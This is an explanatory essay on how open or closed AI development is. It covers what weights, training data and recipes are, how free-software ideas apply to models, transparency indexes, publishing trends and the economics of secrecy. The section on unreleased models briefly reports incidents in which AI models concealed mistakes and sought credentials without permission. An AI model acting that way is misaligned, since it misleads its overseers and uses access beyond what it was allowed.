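# Open-source AI and closed development: what happens to free software and public scrutiny if frontier knowledge becomes secret

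## What is open, what is closed, and what could become secret?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The developer produces the weights through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Open-source AI means publishing a model's parts so that people outside the company that made it can run, study and change it. In closed development, the company keeps the parts private, and customers send their questions to its servers.

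Many people who write free software or want to check what AI companies are doing rely on what developers publish. Some expect developers to publish less as the field matures, until a few organisations hold both the most capable models (the frontier) and the knowledge of how to build them. What is becoming closed, and who loses by it, differs across the parts of model development.

### How a model is made

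Few developers describe the whole process in public. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi is one that does. Its *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models, the largest with about 379 billion weights.

The team first gathered web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific papers. It also generated text by machine, which makes up about 10 trillion tokens of the training data (a token is a word or a piece of one). Pre-training comes next and takes most of the computing power. The model acquires most of its knowledge in this stage by learning to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens. A mistake at that scale is expensive, so the team used small experiments beforehand to settle the main choices, such as how much of the text should come from the web.

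Mid-training continues the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and increases the amount the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens. In post-training, the model instead carries out tasks, such as running searches or working in a sealed-off computer. A checking program scores the outcome, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model this way, merged them into one set of weights in a few minutes, tested the result and used worked examples to fill the gaps. Developers test the model throughout training and use the scores to help choose later data.

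Each stage produces something that a developer can publish or keep secret. For the six K2-Horizon models, these products include 380 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training), 21.6 terabytes of data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 repositories of code. The final weights of the largest model take up 758 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight, and would fit on an ordinary external drive. Developers can also publish or withhold test results and the training recipe, which consists of the data choices, methods, settings and know-how that went into the model. The K2 Team remarks that even developers who let anyone download their weights rarely release their data, checkpoints or development decisions.

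### Source code and the four freedoms

For ordinary programs, people worked out long ago what has to be public. The GNU Project has been building a free operating system since the 1980s, and the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a free program by what its users may do:

- Freedom 0: run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: study how it works, and change it.
- Freedom 2: redistribute copies.
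- Freedom 3: distribute copies of their own modified versions.

The "free" in "free software" refers to liberty, so a seller may charge for a free program. The term "open-source software" reflects a different philosophy but covers nearly the same programs, so people often group the two as FLOSS (free, libre and open-source software).

Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on source code. A programmer writes source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions that the machine runs. Someone who has only the machine instructions can run the program but will struggle to see how it works or to change it. The GNU Project therefore defines source code as the "preferred form of the program for making changes in", and does not count deliberately obscured code.

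A licence can grant the four freedoms without requiring anyone to pass them on. A company may then take the program, improve it, and sell the improved version without releasing the source. Copyleft is a licence condition that prevents this by requiring anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on the same freedoms. The condition applies when a version is distributed. The GNU Project's criteria require a free licence to let people change a program and use the result privately without telling anyone, but they allow it to require the source of versions that someone puts into public use.

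### Why a model has no obvious source

A model's weights are one candidate for the preferred form for making changes to it, since they are what developers need to change it through further training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss institutions behind the Apertus models trained them to understand images and sound. They took the weights of version 1.0, which had learned from 15 trillion tokens, and trained the larger of the two models on about 2 trillion more. People who adapt someone else's model usually fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further, on a far smaller scale, to change what it does.

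A programmer with source code can often find the line that causes a fault, but nobody can read a list of 379 billion numbers that way. Some questions about a model are also hard to answer without its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives an example from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-score method of post-training. Most public work of this kind starts from models whose makers have not revealed the training text. If that text contained the test questions, rewarding the model at random can raise its score as much as rewarding it for right answers. A researcher without the text has no good way to rule this out.

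The data also matters to anyone who wants a model that never learned from a certain collection of books. Fine-tuning will not reliably produce one; the clean method is to remove the books from the data and train again. The data and training code are like a program's source code, and the training run is like compiling it. Compiling a program usually takes minutes, but Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 32 billion weights. They put the cost at $2.75 million.

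The word "source" could therefore mean at least two things, and people disagree about which one a developer owes the public. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people see training data as the equivalent of source code, since the weights encode its statistical properties. Others answer that privacy, licensing and consent often make it hard to release. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a definition for AI that requires users to be free to use, study, modify and share the system, but it requires developers to provide only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data rather than the data itself. Free-software communities still dispute whether that is enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen prominent releases in August 2026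 and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released in September 2026, is a closed model. Anthropic keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, from the previous generation, only to a small number of trusted partners.

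Closed developers still publish some information about their models. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, but it described the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets and synthetic data. A separate disclosure by Anthropic (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds when its crawlers collected pages (March 2024 to July 2026) and some broad categories of content. These details give outsiders a rough idea of what the training data contained, but not enough to repeat the training.

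Customers of a closed model also depend on the developer's terms and on the developer keeping the service available. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, as Willison noted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Willison also records that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026 to comply with US export controls.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, usually without the training data or the full training code. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, sells access to it as a service and also released its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page accompanying the download, calls the model "open-weight". In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Willison (2026) credits the company for never calling the licence open source.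 That term would not fit, because the licence requires a business that runs models as a service for others, and whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The GNU Project considers a program nonfree if its licence denies any of the freedoms to some users, so K3 is nonfree by that standard.

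Being able to download the weights still makes a big difference. When Willison wrote on the day of the release, seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services. If Moonshot went bankrupt or changed its mind, those copies would still work for anyone with the hardware to run them (Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips). Moonshot also published a technical report and code, but not the training data. The inventory in *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, lists six code repositories under the permissive MIT and Apache licences. According to Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot went on to release the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November.

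A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, so others can study how it was made and repeat the process. One example is Apertus 1.5, which is available in sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights. Xu and colleagues list five things that must be open: weights, data, code, recipes and values. By values they mean a published charter that guided how they trained the model to behave. Openness varies even among these models. Anyone who downloads the finished Apertus models must first accept a use policy, which is hard to reconcile with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The K2 Team publishes its pre-training data, but for the later stages it supplies programs that regenerate the data instead of the data itself.

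| | Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Apertus 1.5 (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Through a service, on Anthropic's terms | On one's own machines or any host's; large hosting businesses need an agreement | On one's own machines, after accepting a use policy |
| Study | Its answers and Anthropic's reports | Weights, technical report, some of the code | Weights, checkpoints, data, code |
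| Change | The instructions it receives | The weights, by fine-tuning | The weights, or the data and any stage of training |
| Rebuild | No | No, because the data is missing | Yes, given enough computing power |

Fully open models are weaker, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of work with software tools, the K2 Team reports 65.3 for its largest model. Moonshot AI lists 76.5 for Kimi K3 and 77.9 for Claude Fable 5. Each team ran or collected its own figures, so the 1.4-point gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 probably means little. The 11.2-point gap between the K2 Team's model and Kimi K3 is harder to attribute to differences in testing.

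### Five things that can be secret

A developer can keep secret its scientific findings, its training recipe (including the data), a model's weights, unwritten know-how, or the existence and abilities of unreleased models. It can also release one of these and withhold another, as Moonshot did when it released weights but not the training data.

In AI, the important part of science is the general findings that other teams can use in their own models, a narrower category than what I would ordinarily call science, which is anything in a journal.

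The K2 Team took the dimensions of three of its models from Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight family, and the design of its two largest sparse models from a paper by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. It needed no one's permission or help to do this. When developers stop publishing such findings, other teams have to rediscover them.

The training recipe is more specific, and a team can know all the published science without knowing which 22 trillion tokens to train on or in what order. The K2 Team says that open releases disclose the pipelines that produce training data less often than any other part of development. Post-training may be making recipes more valuable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second International AI Safety Report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, although more computing power for the initial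 training still helps.

Weights are the easiest secret to lose in full, because anyone who copies the file has the model, even without understanding how it was made. But a person with all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights cannot simply read from them how Moonshot made the model.

Tacit know-how is what experienced staff can do but have not written down, which makes it hard to document. The unusually frank reports include some examples. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics training to its smallest model, the model's outputs lost their variety and learning broke down, so the team alternated mathematics with coding. Its other small models tended to fall into repetitive loops and needed an extra stage of training to fix this. Ettinger and colleagues note that their 56-day schedule mostly reflects applying the best recipe they already had, and excludes research that might have made it longer.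 Until a team writes such lessons into its recipe, where anyone can use them, they reach other organizations only when employees leave.

Developers can keep secret not only how they build models but also which unreleased models they have and what those models can do. Sometimes the public knows about a model but cannot use it. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes the strictly limited distribution of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from early April 2026. Sometimes the public learns about a model only after the developer has put it to use. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), disclosed that an early version of K3 had already done most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run a model on its chips. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any release. A free-software project that wants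 a model to run and adapt suffers most when developers stop releasing weights and recipes. For a regulator or an academic trying to check a developer, undisclosed internal use of a model may matter more, and they cannot discover it by downloading last year's weights.

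## How much has AI research already closed?

The training recipe has closed the most of these five kinds of knowledge. Developers often keep it secret even when they release their weights. The strongest American models are closed, but developers still release weights for other models, and OpenAI and Meta have both resumed releasing some. Universities and Chinese developers still publish general findings, while the American companies at the frontier say less about how their best models work. Outsiders learn about unreleased models mostly when a developer chooses to tell them, and nobody has a good measure of unwritten know-how.

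### How the large companies stopped sharing

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Publishing was normal for the industry then. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) recounts that large technology companies had spent about a decade luring academics out of universities, partly by promising that they could go on publishing. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models.

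GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, was an early exception. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes how OpenAI, worried about misuse, released it in stages, starting with a smaller, less capable version and publishing the full model months later. OpenAI never published the full GPT-4 model after introducing it in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power, the data and the training method. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, said he expected it to become obvious to everyone within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

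By February 2024, Albergotti found, the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Google had shared little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said it would still publish all its safety research but would hold back findings about capabilities. Daniel Zhang, who worked on policy at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said that big companies still published plenty of papers but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked, and later evidence supports him.

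Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former staff, that the company had introduced a six-month wait before researchers could publish generative AI papers it considered strategic. Meta stayed open longest, and in 2024 Albergotti still called it the lone outlier because it published its research and released the weights of its Llama models. In July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and it later closed its flagship models.

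### The Transparency Index

A handful of famous companies may not represent the field, so several groups have tried to measure how much companies disclose. The best-known attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, with one point for each of 100 indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. For example, a company gets one point for disclosing how much data it used and another for disclosing which languages the text was in.

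| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents that the researchers collected |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six |

The researchers caused much of the rise in 2024 by asking companies to submit reports, which could include information the companies had never published. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. The public learned more as a result, but it took persistent outsiders to get that information, so the rise is little evidence of what companies would have disclosed unprompted.

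The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues replaced the indicators and made several of them more demanding. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly, with DeepSeek getting 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49 instead of 40.69.

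Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, one of the more transparent companies, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of them in 2025. The ranking also changed. Among the six companies with scores in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI took the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Tougher criteria do not easily explain this change, since every company faced the same ones, although new questions can suit some companies better than others.

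The size of the fall varied widely by company. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and that of Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18. Mistral did not write its own report in 2025, so part of its drop may come from no longer answering questions, which also makes it less open. OpenAI lost 14 points. Amazon lost two, Anthropic five and Google six, and the harder indicators could explain all of those three losses. IBM rose to 95, the highest score in any edition.

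No company in the 2025 edition adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

The index counts public statements about a company's flagship model, so a company could score well without publishing any new science, and a secret successor would barely affect the result. Information shared only with a regulator does not count either. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. The scores are also ageing. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 edition as the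 current one.

### Open weights without the recipe

Developers that release their weights differ widely in what else they disclose. Wan and colleagues scored five developers with open flagship models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models have far more influence, averaged 30.

To see whether disclosure was getting worse, Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the same criteria to older and newer models. They checked the official documents for 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 of the 2025 indicators, all related to pre-training. A language model did the first pass, and the two researchers checked every entry. Of the releases, 27 were open-weight and 14 came with substantial access to training code and data.

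They then compared each release with the previous one in its family, making 24 comparisons across ten families. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6 out of 24, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Microsoft's Phi models rose from 5 to 9, then fell to 7 and 3. Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6 and then recovered to 8, but without regaining its early detail about data sources. For the first Llama, Meta named its sources and the proportion in which it sampled each. For later versions, it gave broader descriptions or percentages for whole categories, though it explained more about how it cleaned the text.

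Open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points and the more open group averaged 16.07. Some of that gap is built in, because access to code and data helped determine both an entry's group and its score. The results on individual requirements are more informative. Of the 27 open-weight entries, 23 met the requirement on the amount of data, but only five met the one on how the developer acquired it. None met the requirements on the mix of subject areas or on access to training code.

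A missing point does not always mean that a developer withheld information. Olmo 3 did not earn the point for computing power that its predecessor had earned, although Ettinger and colleagues published the number of chips and days used and the cost. Islam and Zaman explain that a report could contain useful figures and still lack the detail needed to meet a criterion. They also chose their sample by hand and left out post-training, which may be the part of training that developers most want to protect.

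Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, also covers closed models, using a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Of 95 such models from 2025, 45 were available through an API, a service that other programs can call. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 and made it open source for four. In 2020, the list had about as many models with open-source training code as with unreleased code. So developers now withhold training code for many models besides those they sell only as a service.

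OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many weights several of their most resource-intensive models have, how large the datasets were or how long training took. Outsiders can reconstruct a little of this. Epoch AI estimates computing power from the hardware and how the developer used it, or infers it from test scores. Outsiders have no comparable way to work out which books a company trained on.

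Epoch AI's list consists of models its staff pick because they advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations, not a random sample. The 2025 list has 87 models from industry alone and one from academia, so it represents prominent commercial models much better than AI research as a whole.

### Scientific papers

AI research at academic conferences has become more open. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The rise began before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, so the researchers attribute it to a wider change in habits.

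They also estimate that the share of papers that others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate is much less reliable because it depends on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, and five of 15 that shared only data.

The main problem with using these results to judge closure is that they cover only published papers. If a company stops publishing its best work, that work drops out of the sample, and the share of open papers may even go up. The figures show that people who publish share more with their readers than before, but don't measure how much research goes unpublished.

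In *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a bioRxiv preprint from July 2026, Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis looked for papers on which any of 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion had a leading role. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies had never led one. In 2025 the group led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about 0.1%.

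Sixteen of the 317 companies published 59.9% of the group's papers and received 92% of its citations. OpenAI alone received 39.4% of the citations, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers, and the company now employs about 4,500 people. A company's valuation was almost uncorrelated with the number of papers it published (0.017), so investors do not seem to reward publication.

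These numbers show a low level of publishing but not a decline. Many of the 317 companies probably build products on other people's models and never had much science to publish. The count also leaves out papers that a company contributed to but did not lead, and researchers who did not disclose their employer. The biggest omission is large public companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, which run some of the industry's main research laboratories.

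*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers those companies and reports that the percentage of papers with industry funding has declined by 14% since 2020, while other researchers have engaged with such papers more. This modest decline fits Zhang's remark that big companies still publish a lot but explain less about their best models. The number of papers would hardly change if a company replaced a paper on training its flagship model with one on a minor application.

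Chinese developers have filled part of the gap by publishing designs like those the K2 Team borrowed. Particular companies are therefore withholding general findings more than the field as a whole is, though outsiders cannot tell how valuable the unpublished findings are.

### Weights

OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* also cites Google's Gemma models as open releases. Both companies treat open weights as a sideline and keep their most capable models closed. Meta has since returned to releasing weights. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has also released weights, with Inkling, and so has Amazon, with Ergo. A programmer who wants a model to run and adapt still has more American options than the case of GPT-4 alone would suggest.

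Activity around open models has grown too. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and reports that uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, have tripled since 2023. Upload counts are a poor measure of activity at the frontier, because a fine-tuned copy of a small model counts as much as a new model that cost millions to train.

Many of the strongest open weights come from China, and some now carry conditions, such as Kimi K3's terms for large hosting businesses and Z.ai's terms for GLM-5.3. K3's terms restrict who may make money from the weights more than who can study them. They are more restrictive than licences that allow any use, but much less restrictive than keeping the weights private.

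Users of some closed models can also no longer read everything the model writes. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. Wan and colleagues now give companies a point for making this text available. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its output, including the reasoning.

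### Unreleased models and unwritten know-how

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reports that they solved or made progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that the mass release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars, according to IBTimes UK (2026) in *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*.

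Here OpenAI shared a large body of science but kept the model that produced it private. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the model, and for about 45% of the papers OpenAI supplied code that lets a computer do the checking, as the Xena Project (2026) notes in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. But they cannot try the model on their own problems, and AI researchers learn very little from the manuscripts about how to build one like it. The public did learn that OpenAI had an unreleased model of this strength, but only when the company chose to reveal it.

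Developers have volunteered other information about what happens inside their companies. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, such as concealing mistakes and seeking credentials without permission.

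Outsiders can learn more about internal deployment from either disclosure than from a list of released models. But both disclosures were voluntary, and there is no common standard for what a company should report, so they don't show how much remains undisclosed or prove that this kind of knowledge is opening up.

Some researchers expect more secrecy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews that asked whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Some interviewees pointed to pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from the models and leaks by insiders. Companies could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one internal. Twenty answers are too few to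 support a forecast, but they show that people in the field take the possibility of secrecy seriously.

There is only indirect evidence of how much unwritten know-how has become closed. Such know-how moves with experienced people. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a meeting in San Francisco where researchers worried that too much talent, computing power and data was gathering in a few closed companies. If they are right, the know-how is gathering there too. However, the organisers had called the meeting to promote open research, so this worry was to be expected.

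## Why would a maturing field stop sharing?

Economists who study invention have found several industries in which competitors freely shared technical improvements, though most of those industries later stopped sharing. The usual explanation is that competitors share while a technology is new, when nobody knows how to make it work well and there is little to sell. Leading AI companies also became secretive around the time their models became valuable. But they have some reasons for secrecy that the older industries lacked, and other companies benefit from giving models away.

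### Collective invention

In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen gave the name "collective invention" to the free exchange of technical information among competing firms, which he had found among ironmakers in Cleveland, north-east England, in the second half of the nineteenth century. Osterloh and Rota (2005), in *Open Source Software Development*, explain that these firms did no formal research and had little theory to guide them. Nobody could predict how a change in a blast furnace's design would work without building one. The firms told one another how their furnaces performed, in conversation and in engineering journals, so each could learn from far more trials than it could pay for. The average furnace grew from 50 to 80 feet tall, the temperature of the air blast rose from 600°F to 1,400°F, and furnaces needed much less fuel.

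Allen gave three reasons why a firm would help its competitors. Engineers changed employers and took their knowledge with them, so secrets leaked anyway. The owners enjoyed competing to build the most daring furnace. Most of them also owned iron ore in the district, which gained value whenever anyone found a cheaper way to smelt it.

Mine managers and engineers in Cornwall came to share knowledge about steam engines, but only after a period of monopoly. James Watt's patent of 1769 was so broad that he and his partner could block other engineers' improvements (Nuvolari, 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*). They charged the copper and tin mines a third of what the engine saved in coal. The patent expired in 1800, and in 1811 a group of mine managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly journal that listed the design, operation and performance of the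 district's pumping engines. Between 1821 and the early 1840s, the average weight of water that an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal rose from 28 million pounds to more than 50 million.

Investors in Cornwall usually held shares in several mines, so they cared about engines across the whole district. Engineers worked from job to job, and a good figure in the journal helped them get the next one. They built the most efficient engines of the time but rarely took out patents, accounting for less than 2% of British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852.

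A more recent case is the Homebrew Computer Club, which hobbyists founded at Stanford University in 1975. Steve Wozniak brought the computer he had built, the first Apple, and handed out the plans. In History of Information's *The Homebrew Computer Club Holds its First Meeting*, Wozniak recalls going to people's houses to help them build their own. Then members started companies and had secrets to keep from one another. They stopped coming, and the club disbanded in 1986. Meyer's *Episodes of Collective Invention* draws a general model from this case and from American steelmaking. In the model, hobbyists and start-ups share their experiments through a social network, which creates an industry and then disappears if the new firms keep their research secret.

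### Why the sharing usually ends

Osterloh and Rota think firms have less reason to share once a dominant design arrives, the basic form that most producers settle on. Before then, a firm doesn't know which approach will win, and watching others makes it less likely to get stuck with a bad one. It also has few sales to lose. By publishing, it may persuade others to adopt its approach and then benefit from their improvements. Makers of flat-panel displays were in this phase from 1969 to 1989, and 80 of the 115 firms published at least one scientific paper. Once the design is settled, firms have less to learn from one another and compete over refinements and price.

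Cornwall doesn't fit this explanation well. A typical engine design emerged in 1812, but the *Reporter* continued to appear until 1904. Nuvolari notes that some engineers kept building other designs, so there may still have been plenty to learn.

*Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2017) puts more weight on whether the old technology is still in use. Suppose running costs per unit are c₀ with the old technology and c₁ with the new, and a firm using the new technology must also recover r per unit for its equipment. The price stays near c₀ while the old producers still supply part of the market and the new ones can't expand fast enough to replace them. If a firm using the new technology then lowers its running costs to c₂, it earns about c₀ − c₂ − r per unit. This profit doesn't depend on the costs of other firms using the new technology, so the firm loses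 nothing by telling them how to make the same improvement.

This changes when the old producers have left the market and the new ones can expand freely. Competition then pushes the price down to c₁ + r. A firm that keeps its improvement secret earns an extra c₁ − c₂ on each unit. If it shares the improvement, the price falls again and that extra profit disappears.

Two American industries fit this model quite well. Makers of power looms shared many designs while the looms were replacing hand weaving, because they made their money from cloth. Between 1817 and 1823, the Boston Manufacturing Company earned $8,354 from patent licences and paid $718,000 in dividends. Power looms had replaced hand looms by 1833, and inventors patented all the significant improvements of the 1840s and 1850s. In steelmaking, one engineer remembered that he and engineers from competing mills met "as a band of loving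 brothers". In 1877, the first year in which American steel made by the new Bessemer process accounted for more than half of all rails, the mills restricted their shared patents to existing producers. Other things changed in those years too, so the model probably isn't the whole explanation.

### How free software kept sharing

Free software went on being shared long after it became a big business, and Osterloh and Rota set out to explain why. Sharing usually stops by that point, and it nearly did with software. AT&T distributed its Unix operating system with the source code to universities and companies, whose programmers improved it. In 1983 AT&T released a commercial version without the source and charged $50,000 for a licence, which shut out people who had helped to make Unix. Richard Stallman started the GNU Project the next year to build a free replacement, and wrote a copyleft licence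 so that nobody could close GNU in the same way.

Programmers share software partly because they lose little by doing so. A programmer who fixes a fault for personal use gives up almost nothing by publishing the fix, and others may maintain and improve it. A program divided into separate modules can absorb thousands of such small contributions. But a contributor may create something so valuable that selling it beats sharing it, which Osterloh and Rota call a golden opportunity. Copyleft rules out that choice for anyone who distributes a program built on the shared code. People then contribute more readily because they know that others can't take their work and close it.

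Somebody still has to enforce the rules, and in the journal version, *Open source software development* (2007), Osterloh and Rota attribute most of the enforcement to contributors who care about the community. When the developers of KDE, a desktop for Linux, built it on a toolkit whose licence did not qualify as open source, other programmers refused to support KDE and started a competing desktop, GNOME. The toolkit's owner eventually changed the licence.

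Copyleft transfers badly to frontier AI. Contributing a large training run costs far more than contributing a software fix, which someone can write in an evening. Copyright is also a weak tool here because it covers the wording of a paper or program, not the method behind it. A company can use an idea from a rival's paper in its next model and publish nothing, without breaching any copyleft licence.

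### The value of a lead

The same company might share at one time and not at another, depending on how much its lead over competitors is worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a training method would shorten a lab's lead by four months and bring in outside improvements worth $100 million. If each month of lead is worth $20 million, publishing costs the lab $80 million, for a net gain of $20 million. At $25 million a month, the lab breaks even. At $400 million a month, publishing costs $1.6 billion, for a net loss of $1.5 billion. The same $100 million benefit would then justify giving up only about a week of lead.

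The lab's lead has become worth more between the two cases, as happens when a research project turns into a product with many paying customers, but the lab hasn't become greedier. The answer also depends on what the lab might publish. Releasing the weights of a small or old model may not reduce its lead at all, so OpenAI and Google can release some weights while keeping their best models closed.

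Training costs also discourage sharing. Investors won't pay for a lab's next training run if they expect no return on the current one. Releasing the weights makes a return harder to earn, because any company with enough chips can offer the model as a service without having paid to train it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two papers which found that people can use open-weight models for 70 to 90% less than closed models of similar ability. Such low prices benefit customers but make it much harder for a developer to recover its costs.

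AI that speeds up AI research may strengthen the case for secrecy. A lab with such a model can use its lead to get further ahead, so each month of lead is worth more. It also needs outside improvements less, since its own model can do some of the work that outsiders used to do for free. In the example, both changes make publishing less attractive. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development, which suggests that such AI is no longer a distant prospect. A lab still has to pay for its chips, though, and selling access to its model is an obvious way to do that.

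### Misuse and wartime secrecy

AI companies often say they keep models closed for a different reason, to prevent people from using them to do harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in July 2026 that developers can't withdraw access to an open-weight model or add safeguards after releasing it, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). The provider of a closed service can do both, and that difference is real even if people disagree about how much danger a particular release adds.

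It is hard to tell how much of the secrecy comes from fear of misuse. OpenAI released the code and weights of GPT-1, hesitated over GPT-2, and kept GPT-3 and its successors closed. As critics pointed out, the models were becoming commercially useful over the same period, so either motive could explain the timing. The two motives differ more in what they would lead a company to hide. Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold weights, and perhaps also the methods for producing dangerous abilities. It is a much weaker reason to conceal how many weights a model has or which languages its training data covers, yet companies conceal those things too. I therefore expect commercial motives to explain most of the secrecy about training recipes, and fear of misuse to matter more in decisions about releasing weights.

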